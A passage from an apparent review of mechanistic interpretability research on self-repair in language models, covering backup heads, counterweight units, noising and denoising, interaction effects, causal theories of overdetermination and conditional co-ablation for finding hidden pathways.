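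They first located the core of the judgement in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, and it accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's total effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a chosen dose and measured the contribution $E$ of individual later units. For each unit, they replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner prompt when that prompt's core is set to the mirrored dose, and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive $E$ means that the unit was supporting the correct verdict, and a negative $E$ means that it was opposing it.

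Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution of most units roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the dose, "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and $\gamma$ is the unit's coupling to the core. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. A relay has a positive $\gamma$ and passes the core's signal on.

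The researchers tested 81 units that come after the core, and 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "illusion". Of the other 13 units, seven had couplings close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

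They fitted a straight line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it by predicting the contributions at the two half doses. The predictions were typically off by 9 percent of the unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for these units, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the half doses better. Beyond −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

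The same researchers repeated the test on the name task in GPT-2 small, using a circuit that others had already chosen. They varied the dose of two name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had the strongest coupling, at −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Of the other three heads, two barely responded, and both were on the original list of backup name movers. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. That response straightened when the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head, through which most of the signal had been reaching it.

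Ahmad and colleagues also looked for the couplings in the weights by comparing the direction in which the core writes with the directions each unit reads. In each model, units that aligned more closely with the core tended to have stronger couplings, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. On the name task, this relationship appeared only in the attention heads' query weights, which fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that name movers change where later heads attend.

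The alignment could help someone editing a model list likely compensators before ablating anything, but it only ranks them. It does not show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it tracks the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks the coupling. The main study also covers only one task, measured at one token. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that partial recovery after ablating a model's tendency to refuse requests may work the same way, but they have not tested this.

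### Whether backups are dormant

This account seems to conflict with the usual description of backup heads as idle until needed. Gong and colleagues found that ranking heads by how much damage ablating each one alone causes identifies the eight documented backups only slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much their importance grows after the name movers are removed raises the score to 0.94, which seems to suggest that the ablation activated the backups.

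Both descriptions can be true, because a unit can contribute nothing in the intact model and still have a coupling. The first row below uses the fitted values for a neuron in the Mistral model, and the second uses invented values for a backup.

| Unit | Own | Coupling γ | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral neuron | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
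| Invented backup | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The Mistral neuron pushes against the correct verdict in the intact model, and removing the core's signal halves this effect. The invented backup looks dormant before the ablation and active afterwards, although its coupling stays the same. The law describes how a unit's contribution changes between doses, whereas "dormant" describes the contribution at a single dose.

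Ahmad and colleagues have largely redescribed the backups as counterweights. The new term adds less than it may seem to, since any unit whose contribution grows as the signal shrinks has a negative slope by definition. The paper does add the claim that the growth is gradual and has no threshold. This fits the earlier finding that backup heads' output grew steadily as Gong and colleagues turned down the name movers. A component that had no coupling in the intact model and switched on only under ablation would contradict the claim, and Ahmad and colleagues say they have not ruled out such components.

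Their analysis also matters for removing a behaviour. An ordinary ablation fixes the core at a value unrelated to whether the statement is true, so later units can't use the core's output to distinguish true statements from false ones. If the model still answers correctly, the information must be arriving by another route. Releasing a counterweight can stop it from opposing the right answer, but can't supply the information about which answer is right. So when a behaviour survives an ablation, there is probably a second source of information that an editor would need to find, however much of the measured repair comes from released suppression.

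### Controls for the size of the disturbance

Gong and colleagues found that, on the name task, ablating other heads at a similar depth did similar damage but did not bring out the same backups. This is evidence against the objection that the compensation is just a network's general response to any disturbance of that size.

The most thorough control comes from image recognition. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, another way of passing information between parts of an image. They replaced a block's output with its average and measured the drop in accuracy on 50,000 images. They then took the change this replacement made to the output, shuffled its entries, and applied the shuffled change instead. It is the same size and is applied at the same place,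 but is unrelated to what the block computed.

For single blocks, ablation and the shuffled change did almost the same damage. In the smallest model, the average difference between them was within about 0.04 percentage points of zero, compared with an average drop of 0.34 points from a real ablation. Most of the damage evidently came from the location of the disturbance rather than its content. The control does detect the effect of content in other networks. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, ablating a layer caused a drop up to 4.2 points larger than the shuffled change did.

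Groups of blocks gave a different result. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Kousar and Zia also applied a shuffled disturbance to all six blocks, using the same shuffle for every block in a stage so that the disturbances could still reinforce each other. This lowered performance by 7.8 points, 2.5 times the sum of the drops from disturbing each block alone. Across three model sizes and both types of block, the combined drop was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate drops for removal, compared with 1.4 to 2.5 times for the shuffled disturbances.

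The blocks were therefore compensating for one another, and how they did so depended on what they computed. Kousar and Zia measured accuracy but not each block's response, so the result doesn't show how much of this was self-repair and how much was work the blocks had shared from the start.

For the four pairs of attention blocks with the strongest interactions, a shuffled disturbance of both blocks also did more damage than the two separate disturbances added together, and only one pair differed clearly from this control. Two components can therefore appear to back each other up simply because disturbing any two at once may damage the network more than their separate effects would suggest. A joint ablation in a language model needs a similar control before its extra damage can count as evidence of a hidden pathway.

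### Why training would produce it

It is puzzling that training produces this compensation. No component goes missing when a model runs normally, so capacity that exists only to compensate for missing components would be wasted. Dropout would have explained it, but Chinchilla was trained without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might have an effect similar to dropout even when dropout isn't used. If an update occasionally breaks a component, networks that can tolerate the loss would have an advantage. They call this process "natural dropout". They stress that this is conjecture, and they did not test it. They mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, as another possible cause of the compensation.

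Self-repair may simply be a by-product of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding that normalisation produces repair arithmetically. They also point out that ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Training never shaped the model's behaviour in such states, so some of the reported repair may have no function.

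Copy suppression is the best example of a by-product. The head in layer 10 improves predictions on ordinary text and also makes the model less confident. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall.

McDougall and colleagues suggest that training may form such heads to limit overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or to offset a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use one matrix for both reading and writing tokens. None of these explanations requires the model to have been damaged. They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout.

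Ahmad and colleagues provide some evidence about when the couplings form. They repeated their test on the base versions of their four models, before instruction tuning, and the most prominent counterweights responded there too, often offsetting a larger share of the damage. In the base Qwen model, they restored 22 to 27 percent of the lost margin, compared with 9 to 10 percent in the instruction-tuned version. Pretraining on ordinary text was evidently enough to produce these counterweights. A drive added by later training might therefore come to rely on components that already compensate for one another, even if that training never rewarded the drive for being hard to remove.

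Robustness to damaged input can arise in a similar way. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on undamaged number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers at test time. The models often still predicted the right continuation, which shows that a network can learn to handle a kind of damage that was absent from its training. Ablating all eight heads in a single layer made little difference to this recovery on average, so it did not depend on any one layer's heads. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, accuracy didn't fall to 50 percent until 90 percent of the numbers were corrupted, up from 40 percent before. Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it, and their result doesn't show that the two share a mechanism.

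## Why a single ablation understates a component's role

Suppose that either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour. The output is 1 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still produces the behaviour, and ablating B changes nothing because A does. Ablating both takes the output from 1 to 0. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

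$$1 - (0 + 0) = 1$$

When either of two components can produce a behavior on its own, removing just one leaves the behavior intact. Someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Engineers call this form of passive redundancy an OR gate.

An AND gate produces the behaviour only if both components work. Ablating either or both reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. Here each component's role shows up in a single ablation, but adding the two effects counts the same loss twice.

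### Noising and denoising

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two experiments that treat these gates in opposite ways. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. For example, if the behaviour is answering "Rome", the clean prompt could be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted prompt could be "The Louvre is in".

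Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites one component with its value from the corrupted run. It is a resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input, and it tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component to its clean value, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

| Gate | Both clean | Only A corrupted | Only B corrupted | Both corrupted | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
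|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behavior (an OR gate), noising A alone has no effect because B is still clean. When the behavior needs both (an AND gate), denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted.

Switching to denoising wouldn't solve the problem, since most circuits have steps that depend on each other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because the neuron's clean value already reflects everything upstream of it. Someone who used only denoising to look for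 a drive might find where the drive affects the output but miss everything that produces the drive.

Most automated searches for circuits use noising. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) works backwards from the output, testing each connection by overwriting it. At an OR gate, such a search discards the first connection it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that the reported circuit therefore depends partly on the order of the search.

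They ran both experiments on GPT-2 small. They assigned connections that only noising detected to AND gates, those that only denoising detected to OR gates, and those that both detected to a third type, the ADDER, which sums its inputs. On the name task, removing one connection from an OR gate hardly changed the output. The OR gates almost always joined heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as having the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions.

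Circuits found with both experiments were also more useful for removing a skill. On three narrow tasks, deleting one damaged performance more than deleting a circuit of the same size found with noising alone. The sorting is approximate, though. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, some ADDER connections are misclassified, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number of connections in each search.

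A learned drive poses a more basic problem, because both experiments need a corrupted prompt that closely matches the clean one but lacks the behaviour. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* warns that such pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviours. If a drive acts in nearly every situation, there may be no prompt on which it is off. The experiments also reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden can locate components that distinguish the two, but not those that respond to any political leader.

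Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, suggests a test that doesn't need a matched pair. Besides ablating a component where it is active, a researcher can set its activation high where it is inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. This could reveal one of several redundant sources of a drive, although an unnaturally high activation might produce the behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use.

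### The interaction inside a noising score

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) derive the difference between noising and denoising exactly. Let $Y(r, c)$ be the output when the rest of the network is in state $r$ and the component is in state $c$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

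$$\text{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0) \qquad \text{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

The difference between them is the interaction (INT) between the component and everything that bypasses it:

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT. For component A of the OR gate, the pure indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the noising effect is 1 − 1 = 0. For the AND gate, the pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is +1, so the noising effect is 0 + 1 = 1.

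The OR gate's interaction was +1 at the start of this account and is −1 here because the two definitions compare A's effect in opposite directions. The joint-ablation interaction measures how much more removing A reduces the output when B is already gone, while INT measures how much more A adds to the output when B is present. With only two components, the two values are equal in size and opposite in sign.

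The residual stream carries information around every component in a transformer, so an interaction can arise anywhere. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that its size depends on three things:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how far the corruption moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the network downstream. If the rest of the network just adds the two changes, the interaction is zero.

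The choice of prompts matters because it affects how closely noising and denoising agree on which attention heads are important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head by each method and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

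Agreement on the harder comparisons was often worse in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 on the name task in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 on the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. In the greater-than task, the model reads that something lasted from a year such as 1732 to 17-something and has to give a later year.

Using very similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but both rankings can then miss relevant components. The name task depends on induction heads that help detect the repeated name. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so noising would rank all four induction heads outside the top 26.

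Standard benchmarks may also make the problem look smaller than it is. Some test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs.

The table gives some of their scores for the name task in GPT-2 small, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt has unrelated names. Scores are in logits of margin, and ranks are out of 144 heads.

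| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction | Noising (NIE) | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | +2.58 | −2.28 | +0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | +1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 | 2 | 142 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup | +0.48 | −0.37 | +0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| Layer 9, head 0 | Backup | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 12 | 128 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | +0.02 | +1.06 | +1.08 | 19 | 2 |

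The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. One of the main name movers, a layer 9 head that ranks second by denoising, even appears to harm the task when scored by noising. Denoising instead understates the induction head, which scores close to zero even though the circuit needs it.

A negative interaction shows that something else in the network overlaps with a head, but it doesn't identify what. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated, although backups would be expected to matter more once the name movers are gone. Ablating the name movers did change the effects of other heads on the original backup list. One in layer 10 went from +0.05 to +0.31, and one in layer 11 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to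 helping it by 0.24. Finding these relationships required ablating the heads in combination.

### What joint ablations reveal

The joint effect of ablating a larger group is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger subset. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs alone, so ablating each head individually leaves most of these terms unmeasured.

On the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 in GPT-2 small (in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' numbering) lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the two separate drops combined. The extra drop comes from a function that the two share. Each MLP has a clear effect alone, so a researcher who tested them separately would have found both but underestimated how much the task depends on the pair.

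Interactions can also run the other way, so that ablating more heads does less damage. On the name task, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by an average of 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few outliers don't explain the difference.

The explanation is that the 118 heads outside the circuit have a different effect once the circuit is gone. Ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, so they went from helping the model to pushing it towards the wrong name. Their contribution therefore depends on what else is working. Someone who edits a model by removing a circuit might likewise leave components that behave quite differently without it, and testing those components in the intact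 model would not reveal the change.

Ye (2026) found a much stronger form of redundancy in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, a study of small transformers trained from scratch. Ten networks, identical except for their random starting points, learned to sort lists of three to seven numbers. Each had 20 components, made up of heads and MLPs. Ye tested the networks on longer lists and picked out components that ranked high on a gradient measure but much lower by the effect of ablating them. The gradient measure reflects how sensitive the network's error is to small changes in a component's weights.

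Ablating one of these components reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating all such components in a network together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage, comparing it with the average single loss rather than the sum of the losses. When Ye ablated just two such components per network, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, about four times the sum of two average single losses. The single losses were also bound to be small because Ye chose components that ranked low when ablated.

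The networks varied widely around this average. In one with 73 percent accuracy, ablating these components one at a time raised accuracy by half a point on average, while ablating them together reduced it to zero, so they behaved very nearly like a pure OR gate. In another, ablating a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and ablating them together lowered it by only 14. The same training evidently produced a lot of redundancy in some networks and little in others, so an editor couldn't assume that a target unprotected in one model would be unprotected in the next.

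Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. But the joint ablations suggest that the components matter as a group, as the gradients indicated, and that ablating them one at a time understated their importance.

### Whether a backed-up component is a cause

If the rest of a network can fully replace a component, did that component cause the behaviour? Philosophers have long struggled with the same question about ordinary events. On a simple counterfactual account, which David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller argues that interpretability research largely assumes this account, since researchers ablate a component to test what would have happened without it.

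The account has trouble when an effect has more than one sufficient source. In a case of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so on this account neither throw caused the breakage. Andreas and Günther (2022) describe the same structure with two neurons that fire together, each strongly enough to excite a third. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. The account fails here too, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers.

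Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, in which the main component both produces the behaviour and prevents its backup from contributing. Mueller says that an ordinary ablation would find the main component but not the backup. However, if the backup compensated fully for the loss of the main component, the ablation would miss both.

McGrath and colleagues asked, about their own results, whether responsibility for an answer lies with the layer that produced it in the intact model or with the circuits that take over after an ablation. They suggested looking at actual causality, the study of what caused a particular outcome, and especially at the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.

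Under the definition in Halpern (2015), *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, we still test what would have happened without the candidate cause, but we can hold some other facts fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that those facts must keep their actual values. Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

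Researchers can apply the same test to a network by ablating a component while holding its backups at their outputs from the intact run, as Gong and colleagues did when they froze the eight backup name movers. Measuring a direct effect is a stricter version of the test because it holds every other component fixed. By this standard, a component with a large direct effect can be a cause of the answer even if the network would have fully repaired its loss. Rushing and Nanda raised the puzzle of whether such a head is irrelevant or important. One reply is that the head helped cause the answer, though the model would have produced the same answer without it.

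The test gives a different result in cases of overdetermination, such as when both components of an OR gate are working. Ablating A while holding B at its actual value leaves the output at 1, so A fails the test. Only A and B together pass, so each is part of a cause.

This verdict is open to dispute. In *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models*, Günther wants to allow "A or B" as a cause, which Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl had considered and rejected. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition violate a principle that any such theory should satisfy. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews an extension that replaces the yes-or-no answer with degrees of responsibility. This may suit networks better because their components usually contribute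 by degrees.

An edit meant to remove a drive has to cover its backups, even those that played no part in anything the intact model did. Billy's rock caused nothing, but anyone who wants to keep the bottle whole has to stop Billy as well as Suzy. Even a correct list of the causes of a model's behaviour could therefore omit components that the edit needs to remove.

It is not clear how common pure overdetermination is in large models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it in them, and expected that components sharing a task would mostly contribute additively, each making some measurable difference. The two MLPs on the greater-than task fit that expectation. Ye's most redundant network comes closer to the pure case, but it is tiny, and Ye did not check whether the remaining components changed their behaviour after each ablation.

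Whether two components seem to overlap can also depend on the test. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which help a third predict country names. The first two might seem interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, even though each would matter separately on a broader set.

### Components that matter only to an intermediate step

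A single ablation can also miss a component that helps produce an important intermediate result, because the final output can depend on that result without depending on the component. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain and ducks. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

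The components that produce an important signal in a network may have little measurable effect on the final output. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, found an internal feature that helps continue numbered lists, but its circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on the feature instead of on the model's next token, and found a chain of earlier features. Some detected individual numbers, later ones lists of numbers, and still later ones increasing sequences.

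A drive would probably have intermediate steps of this kind, such as recognising that a situation bears on the drive's outcome. Someone who looked only for components that change the final behaviour could miss those steps. But measuring effects on every intermediate signal also brings in many components that have little to do with the behaviour, and Mueller recommends varied test data to help filter them out.

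### Why rankings often survive

Researchers mapping a circuit have to decide which components belong in it, but they often don't need the exact size of each component's effect. Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging for this purpose because importance is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few components contribute far more than the rest. If one head contributes 3 logits and a typical head contributes 0.05, repairing 70 percent of the important head's loss still leaves an effect of 0.9 logits, 18 times the typical head's whole contribution.

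Heimersheim and Nanda similarly describe backup heads as lossy OR gates. McGrath and colleagues expect automated ablations to retain some signal because compensation is usually incomplete. This is probably why single ablations have found so many real circuits. Even on the name task, where repair is unusually strong, two of the three name movers still rank among the top 12 heads found by noising.

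But the third name mover fell from 2nd to 142nd. A researcher who kept only the heads that helped would have discarded it. One who looked for large effects of either sign would have found it but wrongly concluded that it hurts the task. Rushing and Nanda themselves note that the argument fails when repair is complete or excessive, which can happen on narrow sets of prompts. It is also unreliable for borderline components when some heads receive much more repair than others.

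Mueller also objects that what ablation misses may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, a method that misses redundant components will miss those kinds of behaviour in particular. Nobody knows whether drives are among them. But if training reinforced a drive in many situations and built several routes to it, single ablations would be especially likely to underestimate it.

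The argument also applies only to components that are already important in the intact model. Backups have small effects in that model, and no score measured in it can identify a backup that is completely dormant. A map that leaves out backups may still explain the model's normal behaviour very well, but an edit based on that map could fail to remove the behaviour.

### When ablation overstates a role

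Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes the information a component supplied about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information in its place. If a resample ablation on the name task replaces a head's output with one from a sentence about Alice, the model loses a signal about Mary and gains a false one about Alice.

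Replacing activations with their average can also disrupt a network. Mueller repeats an example from Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, which no input produces, so later layers were never trained to handle it.

Li and Janson's solution is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_A(X,a),\, M(X))\big]$$

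Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ fixed at the constant $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. In practice, Li and Janson start with $a$ at the component's average and improve it by gradient descent.

The remaining loss is a better measure of deletion. Zeros, averages and resampled outputs all ignore the current input, so each amounts to using either one constant or a random choice among several. A random choice can't do better on average than the best constant. The best constant also carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing.

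The extra damage was large. For the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the name task, optimal ablation produced 11.1 percent as much loss as zero ablation, 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation and 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation. The median component probably does little on this task, so these figures may exaggerate the problem for the heads that matter most. Noising with a closely matched prompt came much closer to optimal ablation, with a median ratio of 88.9 percent.

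Optimal ablation does not correct for redundancy. Other components can still compensate, and one half of an OR gate would still score zero. A moderate drop in performance could therefore come from an important component with good backups or from an unimportant one whose replacement disrupted the network. The first error understates a component's importance and the second overstates it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

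The method could even hide some drives. It replaces a component's output with the constant that best preserves the intact model's predictions, so if the component pushed equally hard towards some outcome on every test input, the best constant would reproduce that push. The component would then appear to have no importance. Mean ablation has the same problem, whereas zero ablation would remove the push, along with anything else that later layers depended on.

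## Finding the pathways a single ablation misses

The most direct way to look for a backup pathway is to disable the known one and then test everything else again. Gong and colleagues developed a procedure based on this idea, called conditional co-ablation. Other researchers look for hidden pathways by comparing prompts, correcting gradients or reading the model's weights.

### Conditional co-ablation

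The researcher starts with a set $S$ of components that are already known to produce the behaviour, such as the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and then:

1. runs the intact model on some prompts and records its logits, $z_0$;
2. ablates each other component $u$ alone and records the change, $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$;
3. ablates all of $S$ together, then each $u$ on top of that, and records the further change, $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}$;
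4. ranks the components by how much their effect grew.

The score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If $v_i$ is the change for token $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability the intact model gave that token, then

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

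This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted towards tokens the model considered likely. An ablation that raises every logit by the same amount scores zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score doesn't use the correct answer, so the researcher needs no labels, only prompts on which $S$ is active.

Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component in the intact model may not be enough. Their example has an output of the form

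$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

where $q$ is 1 while the main pathway works and 0 once it is ablated, $b$ is 1 while the backup works, and $w$ is the contribution that favours the answer. A third component, $n$, is also active, but nothing reads its output. While $q = 1$, ablating $b$ changes nothing, and neither does ablating $n$. The gradient is also zero for both. Once $q = 0$, ablating $b$ removes all of $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

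The proof covers only a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. Relations between components can still reveal a backup. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks that of the name movers finds the known backups almost as well as co-ablation does.

A further result connects the score to the interaction effects that single ablations miss. If $I_T$ is the interaction among all the components in a set $T$, the change in $u$'s effect is exactly

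$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

With three name movers, this sum has seven terms: three for $u$ paired with one name mover, three for $u$ with two of them, and one for $u$ with all three. Co-ablation measures the total without computing each one, although terms with opposite signs can cancel. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 283 passes over the prompts, not counting the initial run of the intact model. The whole procedure took six minutes on one GPU for the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

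The sum includes only interactions between $u$ and the components in $S$, so it can miss backups that compensate for each other. Suppose two backups can each replace the main pathway completely. With $S$ ablated, removing either backup changes nothing because the other still works, so both score zero. Single ablation has the same problem with the main pathway.

### How well it finds the known backups

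Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight documented backup name movers. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, where chance is 0.5. Co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on attribution in the intact model. Even at 0.941, a typical backup has about eight other heads ranked above it, and only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight.

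Most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the name movers are removed. Measuring effects only after removal scored 0.758, because that ranking also favours heads that were important all along. The gradient method's score rose from 0.665 to 0.938 when the researchers applied it before and after removal and took the difference. Holding the normalisation divisors fixed raised co-ablation's score to 0.983, mainly by removing spurious growth in heads that weren't backups.

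This test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by measuring what changed after they ablated the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference list from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and copy it, and kept five whose direct contributions were weak. Three were documented backups and two were new. Co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

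Co-ablation needs a correct starting set, but not a complete one. It still scored 0.94 when given only one of the three name movers. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered the score to 0.74. The score was about 0.40 when co-ablation started from random sets of three heads, using the 16 out of 5,000 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage and disturbance to the output. Someone who misidentified a drive's main pathway would therefore get a ranking of backups for something else, and couldn't detect the mistake from the ranking alone.

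A head's place in a ranking doesn't show that it preserves the behaviour, so the researchers took the top eight heads from each of several rankings and ran three further tests on each group.

- **Freezing** is the test the researchers had used on the documented backups, which holds the heads at their intact outputs during the ablation. The number is the extra margin lost.
- **Incompleteness** adds the eight heads to a circuit that lacks backups, then compares how much margin the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are ablated. The number is the gap between the two losses.
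- **Knockout distance** ablates the name movers and the eight heads, and compares the resulting margin with the one left by ablating the name movers and the documented backups. The number is the average difference.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Documented backups included | Freezing loss | Incompleteness | Knockout distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
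| Effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity tracks the name movers | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Corrected gradients, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Without any added heads, the circuit's incompleteness is 0.47, and adding the heads found by co-ablation removes about half of it. Those heads reduce incompleteness more than the documented list does, which suggests that the list omits some heads involved in the repair. But ranking heads by effect after removal reduces incompleteness even more, while finding only one documented backup. Gong and colleagues describe co-ablation's knockout as closely matching the documented one. That seems overstated for the margin, where co-ablation was off by 0.99 and random heads by 1.24, though the output probabilities matched better.

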